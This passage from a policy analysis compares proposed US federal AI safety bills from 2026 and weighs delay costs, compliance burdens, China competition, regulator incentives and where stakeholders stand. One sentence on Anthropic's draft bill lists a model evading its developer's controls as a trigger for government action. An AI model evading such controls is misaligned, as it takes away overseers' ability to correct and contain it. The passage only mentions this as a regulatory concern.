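The SAFE AI draft partly solves the problem of which measures to introduce first. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The delay gives the government time to hire people and write standards, but it is also long enough for each developer to release about five more major models at the same rate. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. Congress could start incident reporting and government access much sooner, since neither needs a reliable pass mark, and the information from both would help researchers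 design better tests.

### What a federal regulator could get wrong

Delaying a safe model has a cost. If Heron would earn Larkfield $5 million a day and bring its users another $5 million in benefits, a 45-day delay would cost $450 million. Developers already test models before release, so a reviewer working alongside them could avoid much of that cost. Companies also seem able to absorb short delays. OpenAI still released Astra in early September after its two-week halt, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a longer delay. However, those companies chose their own timing, and a regulator might choose worse timing.

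A review before *internal* use could slow progress more, because developers use each model to help build the next. People who want slower progress will see this as an advantage, but those who expect AI to cure diseases soon have a good reason to object.

Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $20 million approval process would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion a year and 20% from a startup that earns $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that critics of the June draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime." Exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier removes most of this burden. If a startup reaches the frontier, the government could pay for the tests, which would be simpler if government staff ran them.

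The argument about China depends on what the law delays. A 45-day delay is between a fifth and two-fifths of the four-to-seven-month lead that UK AISI measured over Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. But a developer waiting for permission to sell one model can keep training the next, so a release review should shorten the American lead by much less than 45 days. If the law instead limited internal use or the growth of capabilities, and China didn't adopt similar limits, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and American export controls might not slow them enough to prevent it.

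Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they will get the blame if they approve a model that causes harm, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they delay a useful one. A deadline would help, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the developer can then go ahead, an overworked regulator will let through models it never finished examining. If the developer has to keep waiting, the regulator can block a model by doing nothing.

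This second possibility would also make political misuse easier. A president who disliked a developer could delay its products, or quietly demand that its chatbot give friendlier answers about the government. The worry is plausible after the Fable 5 suspension, in which Commerce shut down a leading product without publishing its evidence. Supporters of a law can fairly answer that the suspension happened without a federal AI regulator, under an export law with no safety standard. A statute could require a public standard, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

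Those protections work better against an order to suspend a model than against a delay in deciding a license application. A judge can review a suspension, but an official who delays an application can always say the tests need more time. On this point, intervening later is safer than requiring a license.

### Who supports what

Anthropic would guard against misuse of the power to block models by tightly limiting it. Under a draft bill the company has pitched to Congress, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that registered evaluators would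 report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Much of the problem is the word "imminent". Commerce might be unable to stop a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the next three years, even though that model could be the most dangerous ever built. Anthropic's wish for a strict test is understandable because it has experienced a poorly explained shutdown, but it also has the most to gain from such a test.

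Other developers have been less specific. Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework in September, and OpenAI's leaders have since called for standards that keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposes one. Even when a company supports regulation in general, Congress therefore has little indication of which of these bills it would accept.

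The advocacy groups are clearer about what they want. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and organizations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and public use. They also wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting these requests. Supporters of the July FRONTIER bill included Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs in the states. One statement collected by Capitol Releases called the bill a step in the right direction but asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

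In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute took nearly the opposite view of state laws. Writing about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londoño argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork of state laws. None of the three current plans would do that.

Axios reported that the White House was already skeptical of strict requirements when the June draft appeared, and Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. Cruz's objection alone stopped Warner's bill that month, so its failure doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Some Republicans were interested in regulation. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentioned a safety bill from Josh Hawley, another Republican, though senators did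 not expect quick progress on any of the bills. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a bill together. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

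*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help three plans written mostly by Democrats. But Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and in early December Celeste Maloy was the only Republican formally backing any of the three.
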